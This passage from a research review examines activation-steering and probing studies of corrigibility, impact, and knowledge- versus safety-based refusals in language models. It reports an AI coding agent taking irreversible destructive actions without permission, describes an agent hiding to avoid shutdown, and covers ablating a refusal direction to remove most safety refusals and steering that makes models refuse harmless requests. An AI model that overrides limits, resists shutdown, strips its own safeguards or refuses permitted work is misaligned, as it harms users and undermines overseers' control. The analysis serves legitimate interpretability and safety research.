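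Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds corrigibility from separate objectives rather than treating it as a single property. The objectives are deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself, with strict priorities among them. Harms and Nayebi disagree about how to design an agent, and neither proposal shows how existing language models represent corrigibility.

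### Activation evidence on shutdown

There is very little evidence of that kind. Potham and Harms list steering and interpretability only as future work, and Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. Davaripour notes that an earlier steering study by Rimsky and colleagues tested corrigibility and survival instinct, among other behaviours.

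Davaripour's own experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Each scenario offered the model a choice between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. Davaripour calculated how a small change to each coordinate of the activation at layer 10 would affect the model's preference for KEEP over STOP, then averaged these gradients over 24 training scenarios to get a single direction. Each scenario appeared with the options in both orders, so that a general preference for answer A or B would tend to cancel out.

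A separate classifier first checked whether a prompt concerned shutdown. If it did and the model chose KEEP, the procedure tried five steering strengths and used the smallest that changed the answer to STOP. In the new scenarios, 84 cases met both conditions. Steering changed the answer in two of them, both about shutting down the model itself. It changed no answers in the 51 cases about shutting down another process or on tasks unrelated to shutdown.

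Even the two successes are weak evidence. In both, the model already chose STOP when the options appeared in the opposite order, so its preference for KEEP was not stable. The procedure also had five chances to change each answer, and Davaripour didn't test random directions with the same number of chances, so a few borderline answers might have changed by chance.

Davaripour suggests that the model may need several directions, perhaps one for its own shutdown and another for the shutdown of other processes. But the success rate could also be low because of the choice of layer, the limit on steering strength or the model's inability to understand the scenarios. We can't tell from this experiment whether acceptance of shutdown is compact or diffuse, and it didn't test whether a model accepts changes to its goals.

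### Whether sycophancy can stand in for corrigibility

We can learn almost nothing from results on sycophancy about how compactly models represent corrigibility. Directions for one kind of sycophancy often fail to transfer to another. Models represent praise separately from agreement, and in Llama-3.1-8B, directions for giving in on facts transfer poorly to giving in on opinions. We have no good reason to expect better transfer to accepting shutdown, which doesn't involve abandoning a belief or flattering anyone. Evidence about obedience is hardly more useful. Wang and colleagues couldn't reliably control instructed refusals with five directions, but those refusals involved following a prompt, not accepting a change to the model itself.

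Sycophancy and corrigibility can also require opposite behaviour. A corrigible model volunteers bad news about itself, while a sycophantic one tells people what they want to hear. Suppressing a direction associated with giving in might make a model more honest with users but less willing to accept correction from its developers. None of these sycophancy studies tested for that side effect.

Researchers could test the connection between sycophancy and corrigibility by giving a model the same correction from its developer and from a stranger with no authority over it. A model that simply gives in under pressure would accept both, while a corrigible one would accept only the developer's. Researchers could then check whether a sycophancy direction affects the two responses equally, and whether a different direction tracks who is entitled to make the correction.

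## Impact: stakes, risk and the size of effects

An AI that asks for advice before doing anything irreversible has to tell large effects from small ones. It can't judge size by harm, because people may welcome a large change and be hurt by a small one. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, have tried to define impact without listing everything people care about.

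### Breaking a vase and moving it

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty of β × d from the agent's reward, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets the penalty's weight. An agent can then still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

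Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, as does *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

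Suppose a vase stands at the left end of a shelf. In one step, the agent can move it to the right end or break it, and it can't mend a broken vase. Each step of delay multiplies the value of reaching a state by 0.9. Four measures of d give:

| Measure | Moving the vase | Breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects changed | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability: how hard it is to get back to the baseline | 0.10 | 1 |
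| Relative reachability: average loss of access to all states | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Attainable utility: average change in how well an agent could achieve various goals | 0.07 | 0.67 |

The vase has three possible states: on the left, on the right and broken. Moving it from left to right lowers access to the left state from 1 to 0.9, so the average loss over the three states is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Breaking it lowers access to the left state from 1 to 0 and to the right state from 0.9 to 0, so the average loss is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The last row uses one goal for each state and counts gains as well as losses. Moving the vase makes it easier to have it on the right, which adds another 0.1 to the total.

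Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off increases what it can achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. In Harms's formula for corrigibility, "low impact" instead means having little effect on the principal's values.

The measures also differ in how they scale with the amount of damage. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but it levels off quickly. If there are 100 vases and we ignore delays, breaking one puts half of all the combinations of whole and broken vases out of reach, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking ten gives 0.999, so breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001. Attainable utility with one goal per vase gives 0.01 for one vase, 0.1 for ten and 1 for all 100.

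These numbers depend on what we average over, and human values can enter through that choice. Someone counting changed objects has to decide which ones to include and whether moving an object matters as much as breaking it. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so it depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Attainable utility depends on the goals chosen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to arbitrary scoring functions, which could include as much human judgement as the designer likes.

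Turner and colleagues used random goals, which contain no information about what people want. In a small grid world, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner and getting it stuck. They think this works because abilities are correlated. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. This is good evidence that defining impact takes less human input than defining harm, but the designers had already decided that the grid worlds contained things like crates, vases and people. Without such choices, random goals for the real world might mostly concern the positions of dust particles.

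### An argument from distant effects

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a possible answer to the dust problem. Very little information about an object reaches distant parts of the world, because noise destroys the rest. Someone in another city may learn that a vase broke, but not where each speck of dust landed. Most things in a large world are far apart, so most goals depend mainly on the information that travels far. Averaging over many goals should therefore pick out features such as whether the vase is whole. Wentworth calls these features natural abstractions and expects many kinds of mind to share them.

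If this is right, a language model would benefit from learning the features that impact depends on. But it could learn them without representing impact compactly. For example, it could represent whether a vase is whole and whether a database still exists along separate directions, and never combine them into one measure of how much has changed.

The argument is also more about the size of a change than its importance to people, because an average over all possible goals gives no special weight to what people care about, such as mood. Wentworth thinks that attainable utility would more or less work for telling an AI not to wreck the world, but that a low-impact machine would be of limited use. For example, if someone asked it for a material that takes enormous amounts of energy to produce, it would make as little as possible.

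### High-stakes prompts

The closest thing to a well-tested impact probe detects high-stakes conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines these as contexts in which a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. The team had GPT-4o invent high- and low-stakes situations and then write messages for each, varying the language, length, tone and style. They discarded examples that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "trivial". They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B.

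The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, requests to use software tools, posts about mental health and attempts to elicit harmful replies. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text.

The strongest probe on the development data used two learned vectors, one to score each token and one to decide how much weight it gets. A probe that averaged the activations and projected them onto one direction did almost as well. A single direction found in synthetic text therefore works across quite different subjects, which is some evidence that the representation of impact has a compact core.

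The AUROC probably overstates how well the probes would do in practice, because the researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels. Individual words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

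Transfer may also depend on model size. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained similar probes on a smaller model. The probes had AUROCs of 0.885 to 0.996 on the kind of data they were trained on, but the best reached only 0.774 on one of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, a collection of conversations from Anthropic. The two-vector probe scored 0.755 on that set, compared with about 0.96 in the 70B model.

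High-stakes probes, like harm probes, need few examples. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for both. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instructions lost up to 0.21. If a diffuse concept needs more examples to cover all its directions, these results go against the idea that more value-laden concepts are more diffuse. But the number of examples a probe needs is only an indirect sign of the concept's dimension.

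The stakes of a prompt can differ from the impact of the action it leads to. When a doctor asks a model to correct the spelling in a cancer patient's notes, the context is high-stakes, but the correction changes very little. By contrast, an agent casually asked to tidy a shared folder might delete a company's only copy of its accounts. McKenzie and colleagues also describe high stakes in terms of possible harm, so their labels combine how large the consequences are with how bad they are.

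### Utility, probability, risk and power

An earlier study looked for some of the ingredients of impact one at a time. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, showed early chat models such as Llama-2-13B pairs of scenarios that differed in one quality, and took the direction along which the activations varied most. They then tested how accurately each direction sorted new examples:

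| Concept | Accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 92.6% | How likely an event is |
| Risk | 90.7% | How likely and how bad a loss is |
| Morality | 85.0% | Whether conduct is right or wrong |
| Utility | 81.0% | How good or bad a situation is |
| Power | 72.5% | How much someone can make happen |

The most epistemic concept scores highest, but the comparison isn't fair because GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs for probability and risk, while the other examples came from existing datasets and may have been harder. We also can't infer how many directions a concept has from the accuracy of one. For utility, Zou and colleagues examined further directions and found that the first accounted for far more of the variation than any other. However, they used a sentiment classifier to judge whether steering along the first direction worked, so that direction may partly represent a cheerful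 tone.

The study also tested whether risk is built from probability and utility. It defines risk as the expected size of a loss, with gains counted as zero. If an action has a 10% chance of an outcome worth −50 and a 90% chance of one worth 20, its risk is 0.1 × 50, or 5. Another model, Vicuna-33B, wrote five likely consequences for each action. The researchers read the probability and utility of each consequence from Llama-2-13B's activations, computed the risk and compared it with a direct reading along the risk direction. The logarithm of the computed risk was linearly related to the direct reading, most clearly in the earlier layers.

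Risk may therefore add little beyond its two components, in which case it shouldn't count as a separate dimension. But shared vocabulary could also produce the relationship, because alarming actions tend to have alarming consequences and early layers mostly reflect the words in the text.

Power is the closest of the five to impact as Turner and colleagues define it. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, attainable utility measures how much an action changes power. The power direction was the least accurate. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to be less immoral and less power-seeking, its power score in text-based games fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5. They trained against both at once, so the result doesn't show that a model can represent power separately from immorality.

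Two later studies examine other concepts related to impact. *Utility Engineering* (2025) trains linear probes to predict how much a model prefers one outcome to others, and the probes are more accurate in larger models. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) changes how willing Gemma-2-9B is to gamble. Neither study measures the size of an effect, because a model can intensely dislike a small change or gamble for tiny amounts.

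### Severity and destructive actions

Models can rank harms by severity very consistently. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two harms was more severe, with harms ranging from short delays to 100 deaths. They gave each harm a number v and modelled the probability that Qwen calls harm A worse than harm B as 1/(1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)). If v_A is 2 higher than v_B, the probability is 88%. Ranking the harms by v matched the model's answer in 98% of pairs.

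A model can rank harms on a single scale without representing severity along a single direction. The questions forced the model to choose between two harms, and any consistent set of choices fits on a line, even if the model combines dozens of directions to make them. Jaipersaud and Creager didn't examine activations. Severity also combines the size of an effect with how bad it is, since 100 deaths are both a larger and a worse effect than a delay.

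The most direct evidence on irreversible actions comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic studied an early version of the model working as a coding agent. The researchers collected sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files. They restarted each session from just before that action and steered the model as it continued. Steering along directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive actions more common, while directions for frustration or perfectionism made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting.

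None of those directions represents impact, although they all affect how often the model does something irreversible. A latent for "unsafe and risky code" looks like a better candidate, but strongly amplifying it made the model refuse to continue a search for login credentials. Anthropic concluded that the latent also carries a negative connotation.

Another case shows the difference between breaking a rule and having a large effect. The model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing became active, although the effect was close to what the user requested. Similarly, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 represents its destructive actions as transgressive while it carries them out. A monitor built on these signals might miss an enormous change that nobody had forbidden.

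### A test with matched pairs

None of these experiments separates how large an effect is from how bad it is or whether anyone allowed it. Researchers could do this with pairs of actions that use the same words and are equally acceptable, but differ in scale or reversibility. For scale, two numbers can swap places:

- At step 3, the script deletes 9,000 records.
- At step 9,000, the script deletes 3 records.

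Prompts that test for reversibility can keep the action the same and change only an earlier setting. For example, a deletion is recoverable after "Backups: on" but not after "Backups: off". Other pairs should use a setting such as "Permanent deletion: on", so that the word "on" doesn't always go with the recoverable case. Keeping the wording similar matters because probes can react to how a prompt sounds. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

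Existing work on agents provides labels for reversibility. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether they change nothing, can be undone exactly, can be compensated for, or can't be undone. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state. *POLAR* (2026) turns this definition into a graded score.

Some of the large effects should be good, such as vaccinating 9,000 people instead of 3. Both the vaccinations and the deletions should score high on an impact direction, but only the deletions should score high on a harm direction. Other pairs could keep the size fixed and vary the importance, for example by comparing the deletion of 9,000 temporary files with the deletion of 9,000 patient records. These pairs would test whether models represent the size of a change more compactly than its importance.

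Researchers could measure the readout dimension of impact using pairs from ten areas, such as medicine, finance and software, then train a probe on nine areas and test it on the tenth. Repeating this with ten kinds of truth and ten kinds of harm would make the dimension counts comparable. Scale and reversibility might have separate directions.

To test whether a model uses such a direction, researchers could add or erase it in an agent that can ask for confirmation before acting, and record how often the agent asks. They should try several layers, because Jiang found in every pretrained model tested that the layer where a probe works best isn't the one where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. They would also need to compare the effect with those of random, harm and emotion directions, because making Claude Mythos Preview more relaxed changed how often it acted destructively.

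## Refusing for lack of knowledge compared with refusing because of harm

A model may decline a request because it doesn't know the answer or because answering would be harmful. The behaviour is much the same, but the first reason depends on knowledge and the second on values. Researchers can compare the two to vary the kind of reason while holding the behaviour, the topic and most of the wording constant.

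Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts for this purpose. In one set, every prompt asks how to find a phone number, and only the owner of the number changes:

| Reason | The model should decline | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
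| Safety | A named neighbour | The management office of the user's building |

The character has no phone number, and the neighbour's number is private. The prompts on the right are controls. The researchers began this last step with 269 sets and kept only those in which all six models declined both prompts on the left and answered both on the right. Three of the models were chat versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The other three were copies the researchers had trained further, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests.

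### Two directions that largely agree

For each reason for refusing, Son and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between the declined prompts and their controls, at the last token of the prompt. In all six models, the two resulting directions had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, which was a quarter to halfway through the network. The cosine was 0.78 and 0.72 in two newer models, and 0.76 in one of them on a separate collection of 125 matched prompts.

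The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between the two. This figure follows directly from the cosine between the directions, so it is no stronger evidence of a shared signal than the cosine itself. For a cosine of c, the component is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the directions are at right angles.

Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with refusing. In the phone-number example, both controls replace an individual with an institution, so both differences contain something like "person minus institution". The instructions for writing controls recommended public institutions for both reasons for refusing, so the problem isn't limited to this example. Son and colleagues tried to rule out shared wording by showing that the two kinds of declined prompt had less similar activations than the two kinds of control. But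 we would also expect this result if both kinds of control tend to be about the same sort of safe, public subject. A better check would compare answerable prompts about famous individuals with answerable prompts about institutions, and measure how closely the difference in activations aligns with the supposed refusal direction.

### Why one probe transfers better than the other

Son and colleagues then trained probes to tell declined prompts from controls, using one reason at a time, and tested each probe on both. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six models, where 0.5 is guessing:

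| Training data | Tested on knowledge | Tested on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

The knowledge probe is more accurate on knowledge refusals than the safety probe is on safety refusals, but it barely works on safety refusals. The safety probe works about equally well on both kinds. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the signal the two kinds share, while knowledge refusals rely more on a signal specific to them.

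Most of this asymmetry has a simpler explanation, which is that safety refusals are closer to their controls than knowledge refusals are to theirs. Suppose activations scatter around their group averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An accuracy of 0.95 then puts knowledge refusals about 3.3 units from their controls, and an accuracy of 0.84 puts safety refusals about 2.0 units from theirs. The knowledge probe's threshold is halfway between its two groups, about 1.6 units from the controls. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.75, safety refusals are only 1.5 units from their controls along the knowledge probe's direction, so the probe misclassifies more than half of them as answerable prompts.

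If both sets of controls have the same average, this calculation predicts an accuracy of 0.69 for the knowledge probe on safety prompts and 0.88 for the safety probe on knowledge prompts. The real accuracies are somewhat lower, but the predicted gap of 0.19 is close to the observed gaps of 0.22 to 0.27. In this example, both reasons share the common direction to the same degree and differ only in how far a refusal moves the activation. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that one reason has a more specialised representation. Reporting AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help separate the two explanations.

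### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues propose that a signal for refusing, common to both reasons, appears first in a model, and that the specific reason is represented in later layers. To test this, they took the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that the safety direction doesn't share. At every layer, they measured how far the knowledge and safety differences each point along it. Both measurements stayed near zero through most of the network, then diverged sharply near the end.

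They also identified the words that each final-layer direction makes more likely. The shared direction favours "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". In the contrast between the two directions, words such as "presently" fall on the knowledge side, while "illegal" and "privacy" fall on the safety side.

This is a plausible account of how a model composes its reply, but it does not imply that the model decides to refuse before it has a reason. A model that answers a question about the Library of Congress and declines one about a neighbour must already have processed the difference between them. The gap between the two probes also appears from the early layers onwards, so the activations differ according to the reason for refusing well before the final split. The late split more likely reflects the vocabulary of the explanation.

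The late split is also partly a result of the method. Activations tend to grow with depth, and the researchers didn't rescale the differences before measuring them, so two differences at a constant angle would seem to move apart as they got longer. At the final layer, the unshared parts of the two directions are exact opposites by definition.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of a smaller model, also suggests that late directions track wording. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, nearly always opens refusals for lack of knowledge by mentioning its knowledge cutoff. The probe for refusals mostly detects that the model is about to produce this opening, and the study finds no sign that the probe detects a general sense of not knowing. The difference in means gives a different direction, which tracks the topic and how current the question is.

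### Why other studies find much less overlap

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares three reasons for declining to answer, mainly in Qwen3-4B, using pairs of prompts. The knowledge pairs apply the same question to a real thing and an invented one, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. The harm pairs change the task, for example from picking a lock to planning a week's meals. The ambiguity pairs remove a detail, such as the year of a *Casino Royale* film, or substitute a name that could refer to several things.

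The cosine between the knowledge and harm directions was only 0.19. It was 0.16 between knowledge and ambiguity and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These values could be low because the models, layers, filtering and method of building pairs differed from those in Son and colleagues' study.

The choice of model probably explains little of the difference. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) made the same kind of comparison in Gemma-2-9B and found a cosine of 0.12 between safety refusal and declining for lack of knowledge, while Son and colleagues found 0.71 in the same model. The reasoning mode Itai and colleagues used may still matter. They mostly had Qwen3-4B reason at length before answering, so whether it would decline may not have been determined by the end of the prompt, where they read the activations.

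The choice of layers doesn't explain much either. Son and colleagues chose the layer with the highest cosine, which raises their result, but Aaliyan measured every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found a maximum of only 0.18 and a mean of 0.05. Itai and colleagues compared the knowledge direction at layer 19 with the harm direction at layer 17, the layers where each had the most effect on behaviour, and this lowered their cosine somewhat. If the harm direction rotated between those layers until its two versions had a cosine of 0.8, and the rotation was unrelated to knowledge, comparing both directions at layer 19 would raise the cosine only from 0.19 to about 0.24.

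The two studies also differ in how they filtered and paired their prompts. Itai and colleagues checked that their pairs made sense, but not that the model refused one prompt and answered the other. Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful test prompts but not all the questions about invented things. Itai and colleagues also matched prompts only within each reason for refusing, so their knowledge prompts are trivia questions while their harmful prompts are instructions. Son and colleagues matched topic and wording across both reasons.

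A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose declining a prompt always moves the activation by 1 along a shared refusal direction, and each reason also adds a shift of its own, at right angles to everything else. The model declines every harmful prompt but may decline only some of the questions it can't answer:

| Size of each reason's own shift | Unknown questions declined | Cosine between the two directions |
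|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | Half | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | All | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | Half | 0.18 |

The first row resembles Son and colleagues' result and the last resembles Itai and colleagues', although both rows have the same shared refusal signal. Changing the prompts' content lowers the cosine similarity more than removing the filter does.

The two cosines measure different things, so neither is the correct one. Tightly matched prompts that the model reliably declines mostly isolate the decision to refuse, while loosely matched prompts capture more of the subject matter that leads to it. Comparing an epistemic concept with a value-laden one requires measuring the reasons for refusal, so a high cosine between refusal directions is weak evidence about whether a model represents not knowing and harm in similar ways.

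*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between recognising that a question has no possible answer and responding to it appropriately. Across 11 models, the directions for recognising and responding had a cosine of 0.40 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.08, respectively, with the direction for safety refusal. The models rarely used standard refusal language on these questions, which may be why neither direction overlaps much with safety refusal. The gap between recognising and responding resembles the one Zhao and colleagues found between harm and refusal.

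### What happens when researchers intervene

Aaliyan tested whether the two kinds of refusal depend on each other by removing the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B and measuring both behaviours. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%. The model still declined 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 82% before, a difference that chance could easily explain.

But a low cosine between two directions doesn't guarantee that they are independent. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction from Qwen3-4B's activations, the model became more willing to invent answers. Asked who played a nonexistent character in a real film, it originally said it didn't recall the character, but after the subtraction it named an actress. Subtracting random directions of the same size had no clear effect. The knowledge and harm directions each affected all three behaviours, while the ambiguity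 direction affected knowledge but not harm.

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar side effects in three models from different families. They computed a direction for each of three kinds of unanswerable question: questions whose source text lacks the answer, unsolvable maths problems and questions with a false premise. They then extracted the largest component the three directions shared.

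Adding that single direction made the models decline between 88% and 93% of ordinary trivia questions that hadn't been used to find it. The replies were worded differently from safety refusals. When asked which woman had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama steered with this direction replied that there was no record of such a woman, while Llama steered with the safety direction replied flatly that it couldn't provide the information. However, changing the abstention direction also affected how the models responded to harmful requests, and part of this effect remained after the researchers removed the overlap with the safety direction.

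Itai and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both suppressed refusals for lack of knowledge by subtracting a direction. In Aaliyan's work, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, but removing the direction for not knowing had little effect on how often the model declined, which seems to conflict with the other two results.

Research on how models recognise names suggests an explanation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found SAE latents that track whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), whose work Itai and colleagues summarise, found that the model declines to answer by default. Features for known entities switch off this default, and if they activate by mistake, the model invents an answer.

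In a model like this, "unknown" is the absence of a signal. Suppose a known name puts the activation at 1 along some direction, an unknown name leaves it at 0, and the model declines whenever the value is below 0.5. Ablating the direction sets every value to 0. The model still declines questions about unknown names, as Aaliyan found, and should also start declining questions it could have answered. Steering by 1 towards "known" moves an unknown name from 0 to 1, so the model makes up an answer. In this example, the direction completely controls whether the model declines, but it can appear not to matter because ablating it doesn't change the response to unknown names. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether ablation makes a model decline easy questions.

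### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models may also refuse for reasons other than harm or lack of knowledge. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person with a body and a past. The last is the mistaken refusal of harmless requests. None isolates a lack of knowledge, although the category for requests with no determinate answer comes close.

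Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical in Gemma, but only 18 of the 55 pairs of directions fell in that range, and 26 were higher. The directions for hate speech and crime were the most alike, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were nearly at right angles (−0.06). Chance variation can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

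Cosines around 0.5 could arise even without a shared signal, because the researchers compared ten of the categories with the same pool of harmless prompts. Reblitz-Richardson found that sharing one set of neutral sentences can make even unrelated concepts look this similar.

The source of the prompts also has a large effect. The four categories of unsuitable but harmless requests come from a dataset called CoCoNot. The direction for unsafe requests from CoCoNot had an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions for those four categories, while the direction for unsafe requests from another dataset, WildGuardMix, averaged only 0.24. Both sets of unsafe requests are supposed to represent safety, so much of the difference probably comes from how each dataset's prompts are written.

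Steering with any of the directions made the models refuse more, whatever the request. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob, but the results at that setting are nearly identical partly because of a ceiling effect. At a lower strength, the six safety directions made Gemma refuse 96% to 100% of the harmless prompts, while the directions from incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests made it refuse 47% to 71%.

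Different directions also produced different stated reasons for refusing. When the researchers steered with the direction for unsupported requests, Gemma refused a question about stealing on the grounds that it was a text-based AI without a body. With most of the safety directions, it cited law or ethics. The stated reason can therefore change while the model still refuses, and steering can produce a reason that doesn't fit the request. As with refusal cones, finding several directions that all produce refusals doesn't show that the model uses several dimensions to decide whether to refuse.

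Ablation separated the categories better. Removing one direction estimated from harmful requests ended all of Gemma's refusals on hate speech and crime in the test set, but the model still declined 34% to 45% of the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanising requests. Gemma had originally declined all the requests in these four categories, so more than half of those refusals also depended on that direction. Aaliyan found a smaller overlap for questions the model couldn't answer. The result also varies with the prompts used to find the direction. In Gemma, removing a direction estimated from any single category had little effect on a mixed set of refusals.

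### Shared and specific latents

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to explain why different directions have similar effects. They read Gemma's activations just before the reply and ranked each latent by how much more often it was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, a method they adapted from Ferrando and colleagues. They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents for each category. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. They interpret these shared latents as a reusable core for refusal, with a longer tail of latents for particular subjects and styles.

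The lists for humanising requests and mistaken refusals shared more than 93% of their latents at every layer, although their directions had a cosine of only 0.24. This overlap is suspiciously large because an SAE activates few latents at any one token, and the researchers looked at only one token per prompt. If fewer than 1,000 latents show a real difference, latents with no difference will fill the rest of each list. These could easily be the same ones in each list, for example if the software breaks ties by position in the dictionary. Counting only latents with a clear positive difference would show whether this explains the overlap.

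Smaller sets of latents give better evidence. Steering with the average direction of ten top-ranked latents raised refusal rates similarly to steering with the full directions, while random sets of latents had a much weaker effect. But when a language model labelled the top latents from examples, it gave some of them incompatible descriptions. It linked one latent to harmful public messages in the combined data, but to unsupported types of media when it saw only CoCoNot prompts. It linked another to missing attachments in one analysis and to requests for malware in another. Either these latents respond to the coming refusal regardless of the reason for it, or the labels only describe the prompts that the labelling model saw.

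### Which reason has the more compact representation?

Joad and colleagues' cosines allow a rough comparison of readout dimension between four of the safety and policy categories, all from one dataset (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice), and the four non-safety categories, all from CoCoNot. Each direction uses 32 declined prompts, and all eight share the same pool of harmless prompts. The average cosine is 0.81 among the policy categories and 0.64 among the others. If we scale the directions to the same length, the best single line for each group accounts for about 86% of the policy group and 74% of the other.

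By this measure, refusing because of norms is the more compact of the two, which is the opposite of what we would expect if value-laden concepts took up more dimensions. The evidence is modest. Prompts about inappropriate topics and hate speech may simply share more vocabulary than prompts about a missing attachment and the model's childhood. The four non-safety categories together also aren't equivalent to "not knowing". A more direct test would compare several kinds of missing knowledge, such as invented people, private facts and future events, with an equal number of kinds of harm, using Son and colleagues' matching and a separate control for each prompt.

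The studies disagree about whether models separate declined prompts from answerable ones more clearly for harm or for knowledge. Itai and colleagues divided the difference between the group averages by the spread within the groups, and got a maximum of 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for knowledge. Son and colleagues' probes, however, were more accurate for knowledge. The prompt pairs probably explain the disagreement. Itai and colleagues' harm pairs change the whole subject, for example from lock-picking to meal planning, while a real and an invented novel differ only in the title. Son and colleagues' safety pairs are subtler, since telephoning a neighbour and telephoning a management office are both ordinary things to do. Neither result shows how many dimensions the model uses, because two groups can be far apart or close together along a single line.

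The two reasons for refusing are about equally compact when researchers steer a model to refuse. One direction is enough to induce safety refusals, and Lim and colleagues' single direction worked for three sorts of unanswerable question and carried over to trivia. Safety refusal looks more compact in Aaliyan's ablations, which suppress refusals, but a model that declines by default would give the same result even if one direction controlled everything. To rank the two reasons, we would need to compare subtraction along one direction with subtraction along several for each. Counts of latents can't rank them yet either, because the largest comparison may consist mostly of ties.

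Refusing for lack of knowledge probably has a shorter description than refusing because of harm. Given a model and the facts it has stored, the rule "decline if you don't recognise the subject" adds very little to the description, and it covers novels, neighbours and baseball teams. No comparably short rule covers safety, since Son and colleagues' prompts span 20 categories, from stalking to exam cheating, and someone has to decide which requests are acceptable in each one.

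## How fine-tuning on a narrow task spreads

Researchers can test how compactly a model represents harm by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. If harm has a compact core, a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice will probably also give bad financial advice, but if harm is a diffuse cluster, the bad advice should stay mostly within medicine.

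### Emergent misalignment

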